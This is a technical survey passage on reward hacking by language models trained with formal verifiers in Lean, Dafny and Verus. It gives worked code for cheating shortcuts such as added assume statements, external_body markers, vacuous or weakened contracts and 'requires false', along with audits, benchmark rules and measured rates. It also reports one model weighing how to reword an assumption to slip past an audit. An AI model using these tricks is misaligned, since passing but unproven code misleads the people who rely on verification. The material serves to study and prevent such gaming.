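Lean's own leaderboard accepts solutions from outside participants and verifies them with `comparator`. Each entry shows the theorems a system solved, their exact statements and, where available, the proofs, so others can find faulty statements as well as faulty proofs. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads with 264 problems solved.

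Ammanamanchi and colleagues call `comparator` an important step but list the `apply?` bug among the problems it doesn't address. It may catch that bug, though, because it has to match the submitted theorem against a trusted copy, and in Lean 4.9.0 the spurious proofs left no stored theorem to match.

Checking is harder when the participant must also supply definitions. One problem on the leaderboard asks for definitions of the genus of a curve, which is a whole number, and of its Jacobian, a more complicated geometric object. A checker can't compare these definitions with a trusted copy, because supplying them is part of the task. If the problem asked only for a number called the genus, a participant could answer 0. The problem therefore also requires proofs of several theorems that the right definitions should satisfy and most wrong ones would not. How well this works depends on whether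 the theorems rule out every trivial answer, which is the same difficulty that Tan found with Dafny specifications.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend changing how benchmarks state their problems. Most benchmarks write each theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, which adds the theorem to Lean's environment as if someone had proved it. A prover with access to that environment could then cite the theorem instead of proving it. Lean's `proof_wanted` command would remove this loophole because it states a theorem without making it available for use.

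These checks apply only to finished proofs, after the prover has learned whatever its training rewarded. In reply to Rute's list, one forum member urged laboratories to use the safest available checks during training too, even though they are slower, because an axiom audit would have caught this exploit but might miss the next one. Leaderboards also don't show how often provers attempt shortcuts, because they rank provers by problems solved and leave out failed submissions.

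## Dafny and Verus generators given a fixed specification

A Dafny or Verus generator is often given the specification and only has to write a program and a proof that satisfy it. Shortcuts should be easier to prevent or detect here than in Lean mathematics, because the specification sits in a few marked lines that a script can lock or compare with the original. The published rules catch edited specifications and the most common ways of skipping a proof. They don't help if the specification was too weak to begin with, which was the main problem in Tan's Dafny training run.

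### The rules in two benchmarks

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can put back the loop invariants and assertions deleted from 782 verified Dafny programs. An answer succeeded if Dafny verified it, it kept every `requires` and `ensures` clause, and it did not use `assume false` or the annotation that turns verification off. Claude 3 Opus did best, succeeding on 68% of programs with up to ten attempts at each. The main text doesn't report how many answers passed Dafny but broke one of the other two rules.

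A script that applied these rules word for word would still accept this program:

```
method SumTo(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  assume s == n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

The method returns 0 for every n and assumes that 0 is the right answer. The contract is intact, and `assume false` never appears. The rules also protect only the contract. The prompt told models not to change any given line, but a model that couldn't find a loop's invariants could replace the loop with something easier to prove and still meet all three conditions. The whole-program comparison in *DafnyPro* would catch the replacement.

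Some DafnyBench passes also required no proof-writing. Dafny verified 26.9% of the programs with the hints removed, so a model could score 26.9% by returning every file unchanged. CodeLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored 28.0%. If Claude 3 Opus passed every program that needed no hints, it solved about 56% of the rest. Passes on programs that need no hints are valid, but counting them overstates how often a model supplied the missing hints.

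Later work has reused the benchmark more than corrected it. Bursuc and colleagues ran newer models on the original tasks and prompts in 2025. The best single model solved 89% of the tasks, and 96% were solved by at least one model. Ma and colleagues turned the same programs into code-writing tasks and excluded seven because, even with every method body removed, the files still contained a construct that lets the verifier accept them without proof. Those seven are under 1% of the benchmark, but a model could pass them without proving anything.

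In the Vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues lock the contract in a template and scan each answer for bypass patterns. If the scan or the verifier rejects an answer, the model gets the error messages and can try again, up to five attempts in total on most tasks. Some of the patterns came from cheating the team had seen in its own experiments. The main text doesn't report how many answers the scan rejected, which would have given a rate of attempted shortcuts. The split-comment trick never occurred.

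The team also read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, about 120 programs in all, and found no cheating that the scan had missed. By the rule of three, the rate of such cheating in a population like this sample is probably below 2.5%. The specification was too weak in roughly 9% of the successes (with a margin of error of about five percentage points) and was a poor translation of the original task in another 15% (about six points).

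If the same shares applied to every language, models would have solved about 62% of Dafny tasks as intended instead of 82%, and about 34% of Verus tasks instead of 44%. The true reduction is probably smaller for Dafny and larger for Verus, where reviewers saw many specifications that translation had weakened. The sample also gives the 62 big-number tasks in each language as much weight as the hundreds from APPS, a collection of Python programming problems.

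### A reward for weak contracts

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 618 of the Dafny versions of the APPS problems and used another 265 for validation. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify. All other programs earned 0, as did any program that changed the contract or used a banned construct such as `assume false`.

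Whether the reward discouraged cheating depended on the 0.1 given for compiling. Suppose that seven of the eight attempts in a group compile without verifying, and the eighth verifies by deleting a postcondition. The cheating attempt scores 0 and the others score 0.1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so this small gap gives the cheating attempt an advantage of −2.65. If none of the other seven compiles, all eight score 0 and the cheating attempt gets no penalty. Before training, the average validation reward was 0.022, so at most 22% of outputs compiled. The penalty therefore had little effect until the model learned to write code that compiles.

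The reward rose quickly. Because it mixes verified programs with programs that only compile, it gives a range for the share that verified:

```
reward = v + 0.1 × b,   where v = share verified
                              b = share that only compile, between 0 and 1 − v

so v lies between (reward − 0.1) / 0.9 and reward
```

| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward | Validation programs verified |
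|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.022 | 0–2% |
| Step 430 (best) | 0.595 | 0.581 | 53–58% |
| Step 500 (last) | 0.752 | 0.539 | 49–54% |

Tan interprets the last row as overfitting. The widening gap between training and validation is consistent with that, but the fall in validation reward is weak evidence. With one attempt at each of 265 problems, the four-point drop is within the margin of error of about six points. Step 430 was also the best of about 100 evaluations, so some of its lead is probably luck.

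The outputs show more clearly how the model earned the reward. At each evaluation, the pipeline logged the model's answers to the same five validation prompts. Over training, these answers became much shorter and settled into nearly the same text each time. Some were constants, like the 0 for Cowbell Packing. Others called a helper function that already computed the answer, as in the farm-area task, or branched on a predicate that encoded it.

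If two of the five prompts had contracts that a program could satisfy by returning a constant, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks would run from about 5% to 85%.

### Why the drop after filtering is not a shortcut rate

To remove the weak contracts, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, faithfulness to the original problem, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. It removed 71% of the tasks from APPS, which had supplied the first run's data, and 42% of the rest.

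A new run on the filtered tasks did much worse. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. It is tempting to subtract the two final rewards and conclude that about 80% of the first model's reward came from shortcuts:

```
(0.539 − 0.097) / 0.539 = 82%
```

That would be a mistake, because several things changed besides the quality of the contracts. The filter also removed easy tasks, even those with good specifications. The new set drew on sources beyond APPS, and the output format changed from plain Dafny to a structured JSON object that the pipeline had to parse. In a later run with a larger model, about 70% of validation outputs failed to parse at the start of training, so formatting errors may have substantially reduced the smaller model's reward.

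The starting sets also differ because the first run's probably included about 200 tasks that had failed compilation or quality checks. Its 618 and 265 tasks add up to 883, the number of APPS tasks Bursuc and colleagues had generated in Dafny before those checks cut the total to 677. Some of the failed tasks may have been impossible and others trivial, so it's hard to say which way they moved the reward.

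The second run also had a problem that filtering alone can't explain. Its training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090 over the same 30 steps as the held-out reward. The model was getting worse at the tasks it was training on, so its final score is better evidence of unstable training than of how many contracts were weak. At a reward of 0.097, anywhere from 0% to 9.7% of programs could have verified, so the 9.7% "verified pass rate" in Tan's abstract is an upper bound.

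The filter removed 71% of APPS tasks, but that figure is not an estimate of how many had weak contracts. Tan doesn't break the removals down by reason, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that model judges tend to flag too much.

Tan gives a formula for the hack rate, but the chapter on training never reports a value for it. The rate can't be worked out from the reward curves, because a caught cheat and a program that doesn't compile both score 0. One person could have found it by reading the programs that verified at the last checkpoint, since there were only between 129 and 143 of them, out of 265 in the validation set. The formula leaves out constant answers, so those would need a separate count. It would also have helped to score the first model separately on the validation tasks that the filter would keep and those it would remove, because the model, output format and reward would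 then be the same for both groups.

### Several attempts with verifier feedback

Tan's third run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and gave it up to four attempts at each filtered task, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. A caught cheat now scored −0.5, lower than any honest failure, which fixed the weakness in the first reward. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%. Tan compares the final figure with the 9.7% from the single-attempt run, but concedes that the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed. The failure plots show JSON errors and build errors separately but don't show changed contracts, so this run has no hack rate either.

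The extra attempts contributed little. Of 90 successes in the validation logs, 87 came on the first attempt. In the training logs, 558 episodes began with a failed attempt, and in 293 of these (52.5%) the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty replacement. The reward may have encouraged this. An empty method body that compiled earned 0.1, as much as a serious proof missing one obligation, while a serious repair that broke the build earned 0. Empty replacements are not proof shortcuts, because they don't pass, but they are another case of the model earning reward for something other than proving the program correct.

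The 31.1% has also not been audited beyond the filter, and a few weak contracts matter more when the pass rate is low. If 5% of the 230 test tasks, about 12, still have contracts that a constant satisfies, and the model passes all of them that way, they would make up about 16% of its roughly 72 successes.

### An audit that overrules the verifier

Ma and colleagues put much more effort into guarding the contract, and they measured violations. They trained models on the DafnyBench programs and on SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks written for Nagini, a verifier for Python. Each SWE-Proof task models the behavior that a fix to a real software project requires. Over up to 20 turns, the model can run the verifier, execute its code and submit more than once. It returns a complete program, so it can alter the contract, unlike a model in the Vericoding benchmark.

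An audit of every submission parses the contract out of the program and compares it with the original clause by clause. The model may reformat the contract or reorder independent clauses, but the submission fails if the model weakens a postcondition, adds a precondition, narrows a type or deletes a termination measure. The audit then strips comments and text strings, searches for constructs that let the model skip a proof, and rejects only those that were not in the original task.

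| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies with the contract intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered contract, even if the program verifies | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or lower |

The model never gains by altering the contract, even though an altered contract scores better than no answer. It can always submit its unfinished program with the contract intact and score at least 0.

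At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. The rate fell in every DafnyBench run and reached nearly zero for the largest model (35 billion parameters). On the SWE-Proof coding tasks, the same model ended at 0.4%. Verified rates also rose during training, so this is some of the best evidence that a penalty can remove contract editing during training without stopping the model from learning.

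The starting figures are shares of all submissions, not of raw passes, so they aren't shortcut rates. Suppose 15% of a model's submissions are honest passes and 45% fail the audit. The shortcut rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the altered programs would have verified, to 75% (45 out of 60), if all of them would have. Many of the alterations may also have been accidents, such as a clause dropped when the model retyped the file.

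The final figures have the same limitation as LongCat's target-theorem comparison, because the model trained against the audit that measured them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the audit's search for excusing constructs finds only those on its list. In one episode they describe, the contract was impossible to satisfy. The model worked this out and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported no errors. After the audit penalized it, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get through. This is easy to test, because the model can run the audit on a draft before submitting, and the report names the offending clause.

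One episode isn't enough to estimate a rate, but a later experiment is somewhat reassuring. The team had the trained 35-billion-parameter model write a Nagini proof and also repair the actual software project. Over two runs, no submission contained a banned construct, and the median share of submissions that failed the audit was 0.8% and 0.4% in training and zero on held-out tasks. With 109 held-out tasks, the rule of three implies that the model would probably use a banned construct on fewer than about 3% of similar tasks. The model had already trained against the same audit, so this is weak evidence about models that haven't.

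The reward for partial proofs also needed protection against shortcuts. For the task of restoring deleted annotations, Ma and colleagues kept the invariants of a reference proof hidden and gave credit if the model's own annotations were strong enough to imply them. Adding each hidden invariant to the model's loop and checking whether Dafny can prove it is an unreliable test of this. When Dafny checks that an iteration preserves an invariant, it assumes all of the loop's invariants held beforehand, including the new one, so the hidden invariant helps to prove itself. Deliberately empty annotations passed most of these tests, so training with this method would have rewarded the model for writing nothing useful. When the team inserted each invariant as a separate assertion instead, the empty annotations passed only about a third as often.

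None of this detects a contract that was weak from the start. The largest model verified many more held-out DafnyBench tasks when it wrote both code and proof than when it had to prove code it was given. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to proofs being harder to write than code. Another possible reason is that a model writing its own code can choose a program that is easy to prove. This is sensible engineering if the program is correct, but it produces a spurious pass if the contract allows a trivial program. The pass rates can't distinguish these possibilities, and the team didn't report checking whether the verified programs were trivial.

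In the software repairs, a verified proof did not always mean that the software was fixed. At the last evaluation of the better run, 87.2% of the Nagini programs verified with their contracts intact, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests. The model therefore proved its Nagini program correct but failed to fix the software in at least 14.7% of cases, or about one in six of the verified ones. These failures are not shortcuts, because the proof covers the Nagini program and not the repair.

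### Verus

Besides adding an `assume` statement, a model writing Verus can exempt a whole function from checking:

```
#[verifier::external_body]
fn largest(v: &Vec<u64>) -> (m: u64)
    requires v@.len() > 0,
    ensures forall|i: int| 0 <= i < v@.len() ==> v@[i] <= m,
{
    0
}
```

The first line makes Verus accept the contract without checking the body. The contract requires the function to return a number at least as large as every element of the list, but the function always returns 0. Proofs of functions that call it can then rely on the false contract. Programmers use this marker legitimately to wrap code that Verus can't analyze, such as calls to the operating system, so a checker should reject only the markers that the model added.

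Few measured rates exist for these shortcuts. The closest evidence in the Vericoding benchmark is a manual inspection of at most 40 Verus successes, which found no bypass that the automatic checks had missed. That result is consistent with a missed-cheating rate of up to about 7%, and it excludes answers that the checks rejected. A count of rejected answers would also have to separate models that added an assumption from models that left in the benchmark's placeholder, `assume(false)`.

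Ma and colleagues tested their Dafny-trained model on Verus versions of HumanEval, which it had never trained on. It solved 36.6% of 93 coding tasks, up from 17.2% before training, and 13.1% of 84 annotation tasks, up from 9.5%. These strict pass rates count only answers that passed both the verifier and the audit. Without the raw pass rates, we cannot tell how many answers Verus accepted but the audit rejected.

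Several systems use Verus's results to build training data or examples, which carries the risks of expert iteration. According to Bursuc and colleagues, AlphaVerus improves itself by repeatedly translating Dafny programs into Verus and learning from the verifier's feedback. A translation that passes because of an added assumption could then become an example for the next round. So could one with a weakened contract, since AlphaVerus also translates the contract. Ma and colleagues describe AutoVerus as a pipeline that generates, repairs and refines proofs. It doesn't update the model's weights, so it has less opportunity to reinforce a shortcut, though it could still return one as an answer.

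These descriptions explain how the systems work but don't report how many outputs they rejected for added assumptions or exempted functions. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* names contract editing as its models' most common form of cheating, but that doesn't show what share of passing outputs involved cheating. The shortcut rate of Verus generators trained on verifier feedback is best treated as unknown, and the Dafny figures are a poor substitute because Verus proofs are harder for models to write.

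## Generators that write their own specifications

A model that writes its own specification can leave out a postcondition instead of deleting one, and a script that checks for tampering has no original contract to compare the specification with. Dafny will accept the result even if the whole contract is `ensures true`, which any answer satisfies.

The harm from a weak contract depends on the task. If the model only adds a contract to finished code, a weak one doesn't make that code wrong. But Dafny verifies a method call using only the called method's contract, not its body, so a weak contract can make a correct caller impossible to verify. If the model writes the code too, a weak contract also lets wrong code pass.

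### How a contract weakens while the program still verifies

This method returns the absolute value of a number:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y == x || y == -x
  ensures 0 <= y
{
  y := if x < 0 then -x else x;
}
```

Together, the two postconditions allow only one answer for each input. The table shows the contract being weakened in stages. The body above verifies in every row, but from the second row on, wrong bodies verify too.

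| Contract | Answers allowed for x = 3 | A wrong body that also verifies |
|---|---|---|
| y is at least 0, and y is x or −x | 3 | None |
| y is at least 0 and at least x | 3, 4, 5 and so on | Return x if it is positive, otherwise 0 |
| y is at least 0 | 0, 1, 2 and so on | Always return 0 |
| `ensures true` | Any integer | Always return −7 |
| Both original postconditions, plus `requires false` | Any integer | Always return −7 |

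The shortcut in the last row is easy to miss in a review because the postconditions are intact. But the added precondition excludes every input, so the postconditions never apply.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of behaviours, or input-output pairs. A contract is sound if it allows every behaviour the program can produce, and complete if it allows no others. Dafny checks only soundness. All five contracts are sound for the correct body, but only the first is complete.

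A program that satisfies a contract also satisfies every weaker one. Verifier reward is therefore never higher for a strong contract, and it is lower whenever the model can't find the loop invariants needed to prove that the program meets it. Leaving out a clause is also a shortcut that works on nearly every problem.

### Training on verification alone

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, tested the effect of this incentive by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add contracts and loop invariants to finished Dafny programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had translated most of the programs from Python and written their reference contracts. The team used 3,000 programs for fine-tuning, another 4,500 for GRPO and 512 for testing.

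One reward paid for output that compiled and verified. Another paid extra if the contract was at least as strong as the reference, which Dafny tested with two implications:

```
reference precondition ⇒ generated precondition
reference precondition ⇒ (generated postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

The first implication means the generated contract covers every input the reference covers. The second means that, for those inputs, it rules out every answer the reference rules out. Each cell below gives the percentage of test programs that passed verification, then the percentage with a contract at least as strong as the reference.

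| Parameters | After fine-tuning | Verification reward | Verification and comparison reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7 billion | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

For the smallest model, the verification reward raised the number of verified programs from 172 to 475, but the number with a contract as strong as the reference rose only from 92 to 106. If every program with such a contract also verified, as the paper's ranking of outcomes implies, the share of verified programs with a weaker contract rose from 46% to 78% for the smallest model and from 46% to 60% for the largest. With the comparison reward, the share was 54% for the smallest model and 36% for the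 largest.

Yan and colleagues found that the model left out clauses it couldn't prove and added ones that are true of any program. The postconditions for a method that sets up a game board included `-1.111 == -1.111` and `"abc" == "abc"`. A rule that only requires a postcondition to be present would accept these. For another program, which finds the letter p in a grid, the reference required the returned position to hold a p. The model's contract required only that each coordinate lie between −1 and the grid's size, so a program that always returned the top-left corner would satisfy it.

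The 78% is not purely a shortcut rate, because a contract also fails the comparison if it is merely different from the reference or if Dafny can't find the proof. Nearly half of the verified contracts were already weaker after fine-tuning, before any verifier reward, so the increase is better evidence of the reward's effect than the 78% itself.

The result may also depend on when training stops. The training curve for the 3-billion-parameter model shows the share of strong contracts continuing to fall under the verification reward, but the table lists it at 30.7%, up from 26.6% at the start. Both can be true if the share rose early and then declined, in which case the result would look worse with longer training.

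Another experiment suggests that the verification reward also discourages strong contracts. The team measured how often a model, given 128 attempts at a program, found a postcondition stronger than all those the fine-tuned model had produced in 128 attempts. A model trained with the verification and comparison rewards did so for about 8% of programs, and a variant trained without the verification reward did so for more than 17%.

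The comparison reward seems to have made trivial contracts rare. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures by the 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward. Only four had a trivial contract, three of them `ensures true`. Another 51 contracts didn't verify, and 60 were counted as too weak, though for some of those 60 the comparison failed to parse. These counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often a verified contract was weak.

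### Paying for the wrong answers a contract rejects

Comparing a contract with a reference gives an all-or-nothing result, and the model has no incentive to improve once it matches the reference. Huang and colleagues replaced this comparison with tests. A language model proposes inputs for each training program, the pipeline runs the program to get the correct outputs, and the language model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. Each input paired with a wrong output is a "spectest", which a good contract should reject. For `Abs`, four spectests might pair 3 with 0, 3 with 4, −3 with 0, and −3 with −3. The five contracts in the table would reject four, two, one, none and none of these, respectively.

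The reward adds up in steps:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains a readable Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies | 0.30 |
| The contract rejects spectests | Up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

An output scores 0 if it contains an `assume` statement, changes the original code, or includes a vacuous annotation such as `ensures true`, `ensures x == x` or `requires false`. Huang and colleagues report that without the rule against vacuous annotations, the model "quickly collapses" to writing them. They don't say how often this happens, but it fits what happened under the verification reward in *Re:Form*.

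Such a rule can block only the vacuous clauses that its designers anticipated. A clause stating that a list's length is at least 0, which is always true, could still earn 0.5 if it got through. A complete contract earns 1 if it verifies, but only 0.2 if it compiles and the proof fails. Suppose the model can prove the complete contract with probability p:

```
0.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p > 0.5    only if p > 37.5%
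```

Below that, the weak contract earns more on average. Huang and colleagues started from fine-tuned models that had verified 34–53% of the test programs in *Re:Form*, a count that includes weak contracts, which are easier to prove. The spectest reward therefore probably still favoured weak contracts on the harder programs. With only the first three steps of the reward, a weak contract would never earn less than a strong one.

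The team tested each part of the reward by removing it, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Unlike the training programs, the 232 test programs chain several LeetCode functions together. The model made eight attempts at each. The spectest columns show the average share of spectests that the contracts rejected.

| Reward | Verified, one attempt | Verified, best of eight | Spectests rejected, one attempt | Spectests rejected, best of eight |
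|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 1.72% | 4.31% | 17.80% | 20.94% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 7.33% | 22.24% | 24.71% |
| Without spectests | 4.15% | 6.90% | 19.11% | 21.79% |
| Without verification | 1.56% | 2.59% | 29.42% | 36.27% |

Removing the spectests did not cause a collapse, presumably because the rule against vacuous annotations still applied. It also barely changed the verification rate. The gap between 4.42% and 4.15% is about five of 1,856 attempts.

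Training without spectests probably didn't strengthen contracts, even though the resulting model scores slightly higher on spectests than the fine-tuned model. A file that doesn't compile scores 0 on spectests, and training raised the share that compiled from 66% to about 78%. Among files that compiled, contracts rejected about 27% of spectests for the fine-tuned model, about 24% after training without spectests, and about 29% after training with the full reward. So training on verification alone made contracts a little weaker and adding spectests made them a little stronger, though the files that only the trained models could get to compile may be harder cases.

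The spectest columns also include contracts that Dafny did not verify. With the full reward, only 4.42% of attempts verified, so verified contracts account for at most 4.42 of the 22.24 points, and at least four-fifths of the score came from unverified ones. A contract can reject wrong answers without being true. For example, `ensures false` would reject every wrong answer, along with the right ones. This is why the model trained without verification could reject the most spectests while producing fewer verified programs than the model it started from.

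A comparison on the same test programs gives a better idea of how strong the verified contracts were. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on its own reward, and another on a version that replaced the spectests with the all-or-nothing comparison from *Re:Form*:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Verified | At least as strong as the reference | Verified but weaker, as a share of verified |
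|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 5.44% | 2.93% | 46% |
| Comparison reward | 7.81% | 3.02% | 61% |
| Spectest reward | 10.40% | 5.87% | 44% |

The last column again assumes that every contract matching the reference verified. The spectest reward nearly doubled the verification rate without making the verified contracts weaker on average. These shares come from about 100 to 190 verified attempts per model, many of them on the same programs, so the 44% and 46% are effectively equal.

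The size of the gains is uncertain too. The April version of the paper implies that the spectest reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's verification rate by 91% and its spectest score by 34% relative to fine-tuning, while the abstract of another version gives 50% and 26%. The approach also covers a limited range of programs. The team's filters removed more than two-thirds of about 15,900 candidate training programs, mostly because the method sat inside a class or a module, or because the contract couldn't run as a test.

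### Keeping weak contracts out of the examples

A weak contract can spread without any reinforcement learning. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to translate DafnyBench programs into Verus. Translations that passed became prompt examples for the next round, so the team had to filter out any whose contracts had lost a clause.

The pipeline filtered each round's translations in three ways. Text rules removed those containing `assume(false)`, a marker that exempts code from verification, or a trivial precondition. The model also compared each translation with the Dafny original several times, and the pipeline discarded the translation if enough comparisons were unfavourable. Finally, the model tried to exploit the contract by writing the simplest program that satisfied it, such as one that returns an empty array, and the pipeline discarded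 the translation if that program verified. The paper's example is a contract for an array task that omits any condition on the array's length.

The exploit test doesn't need a trusted reference, and when it succeeds, the trivial program is evidence that anyone can inspect. It could still wrongly discard a contract whose correct program is that simple. When the test fails, it proves little. A model trying to exploit `Abs` would quickly find that returning 0 satisfies "y is at least 0". Exploiting "y is at least 0 and at least x" would take a wrong program that uses its input, which a search for trivial answers might miss.

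The model solved 33% of the problems in a Verus version of HumanEval when its prompt included the filtered examples. People wrote the contracts for those problems, so the model could not have raised this score by weakening them.

### How often weak contracts verify

The most extreme measured rate is the one from *Verified but Vacuous*, where 94.7% of verified HumanEval outputs had no postcondition at all. Evidence about less obvious weaknesses comes from Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, a group that overlaps with the one behind *Re:Form*. Their benchmark has 2,389 problems, most of them from LeetCode. The model must write both the program and the contract, and it gets credit only if the two are equivalent. Dafny's ordinary check shows that the program meets the contract. A second check, shown here for a weakened `Abs`, tests whether the contract pins down the answer:

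```
method CheckAbs(x: int)
{
  var y: int := *;              // any integer
  assume y >= 0 && y >= x;      // that meets the contract
  var actual := Abs(x);
  assert y == actual;           // fails for this contract
}
```

Dafny uses only the contract of `Abs` here, so the check tests whether any two answers that meet the contract must be equal. They can differ, because both 3 and 4 meet this contract when x = 3.

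Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model that Zeng and colleagues tested, solved 75.8% of the problems in CloverBench, an older and simpler set, and none in theirs with four attempts at each. A model can fail because its contract is weak, because its program doesn't verify, or because Dafny can't find the equivalence proof, so the zero doesn't mean that every contract was weak.

To build the benchmark, the team first had Claude write a detailed contract for each LeetCode problem, using everything in the description. By their measure, only 7.1% of these contracts were fully correct. They then let the pipeline use weaker contracts that would verify, and it produced verified programs for 75.8% of the problems.

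Some of those verified programs were wrong. The team managed to run 648 of them on LeetCode's unit tests, and 118 (18.2%) failed at least one. That rate is higher than the 11.5% from *Verified but Vacuous*, though conversion errors may have caused some of the failures in both.

Human-written contracts also have faults. In 2024, Misu and colleagues published DafnySynthesis, a set of 153 beginner-level Python problems rewritten in Dafny. According to Yan and colleagues, two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write contracts for 50 such problems. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found 10% of the expert-written contracts wrong, and they found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. If both percentages refer to the whole set, more than a quarter of its contracts are unreliable. A model could match a faulty contract and be counted as correct.

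### When tests, proofs and people disagree

A contract can pass one check and fail another because the checks compare it with different things. Spectests and the equivalence check compare it with the code, a reference comparison measures it against another contract, and a person usually judges it by what the code was meant to do.

| Contract | Spectests | Equivalence check | What a user would want |
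|---|---|---|---|
| `Abs` with a bug, so that it returns x unchanged, and `ensures y == x` | Rejects all | Passes | Wrong |
| A search that returns the first match, with a contract allowing any match | Accepts some | Fails | Often fine |
| 100 divided by x, with a contract covering only exact divisors of 100 | Accepts some | Passes | Too narrow |

The first row uses a buggy program from *Re:Form*. The trained model wrote a sensible contract requiring a non-negative answer, and the program correctly failed verification in Dafny. This is the best possible result for someone looking for bugs, but a verifier reward would score it as a failure and would instead reward a contract that accurately described the buggy behavior. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't try to infer intentions missing from the code.

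The loose contract in the second row may be deliberate. A programmer who promises only that the returned position holds a match can later switch to a faster search that finds a different one. This contract fails the equivalence check because two correct answers can differ. A spectest that replaces the first match with a later one would also count against it, although both answers are acceptable.

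The third row is another contract from *Re:Form*. The method computes 100 / x, and the model's precondition requires x to be non-zero and to divide 100 exactly. Yan and colleagues present this as a success because it exposes the hidden requirement that x must not be 0. But the method also works for x = 3, where it returns 33, and the precondition excludes that input. A spectest with x = 3 would reveal the gap. The equivalence check, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, would miss it because the check assumes that the precondition holds. For the same reason, `requires false` would pass the check.

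The intended safeguard is a further step that translates the contract back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. In the experiments, Claude 4 did this check instead of a user, so the result depended on a model detecting what the contract left out.

Reference comparisons can disagree with spectests just as sharply. Huang and colleagues describe a method, `findItem`, that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract requires only that if the method returns true, a matching item exists. A method that always returned false would satisfy it. The team had eight spectests for this method:

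| Contract for `findItem` | At least as strong as the reference | Spectests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: if the answer is true, a match exists | Yes | 2 of 8 |
| From the comparison reward: also, if the first item matches, the answer is true | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| From the spectest reward: the answer is true exactly when a match exists | Yes | 8 of 8 |

The comparison gives all three contracts full marks, so training on it would not reward a model that had learned to write the second for improving it. Spectests distinguish the contracts, but a perfect score on eight tests doesn't prove that a contract is complete. The "exactly when" contract is complete because it allows only one answer for every list.

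## Model size and general-purpose frontier models

Larger and more capable models might take fewer shortcuts, because they can prove more statements honestly. They might also take more, because they notice loopholes that weaker models miss. Suppose a model uses a shortcut that always passes in a share u of its attempts, and otherwise works honestly and succeeds with probability h. Then

```
shortcut rate = u / (u + (1 − u) × h)
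```

If two models both use shortcuts in 1% of their attempts (u = 1%), a weak model that succeeds on 10% of its honest attempts has a shortcut rate of 9.2%, and a strong model that succeeds on 80% has a rate of 1.2%. The strong model would have to use shortcuts in about 7.5% of its attempts to match the weak one's rate. So a lower rate in a larger model doesn't show that it uses shortcuts in fewer of its attempts, because more honest passes also lower the rate.

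To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same tasks, reward and detector, and report raw and strict passes for each. The obvious comparisons don't meet these conditions. The two spurious PutnamBench proofs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss came from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, not its 671-billion one, but the audit that put the small model's rate at 44% didn't test the large one. Tan changed the reward and the task format when moving from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 30-billion one.

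Other differences between provers can matter more than size. A Goedel prover of nearly the same size as DeepSeek's small model had no admitted steps in the same audit. LongCat-Flash-Prover, with 560 billion parameters, reached 71% during training.

### Sizes of one model family

The cleanest comparison is in the Dafny experiment by Yan and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to add contracts to finished programs. The programs, rewards and check were the same for every size. Extending the earlier calculation for the smallest and largest models to all five sizes gives the share of verified programs whose contract was weaker than the reference:

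| Parameters | After fine-tuning | Verification reward | Verification and comparison reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 46% | 78% | 54% |
| 1.5 billion | 47% | 69% | 44% |
| 3 billion | 45% | 64% | 40% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 66% | 36% |
| 14 billion | 46% | 60% | 36% |

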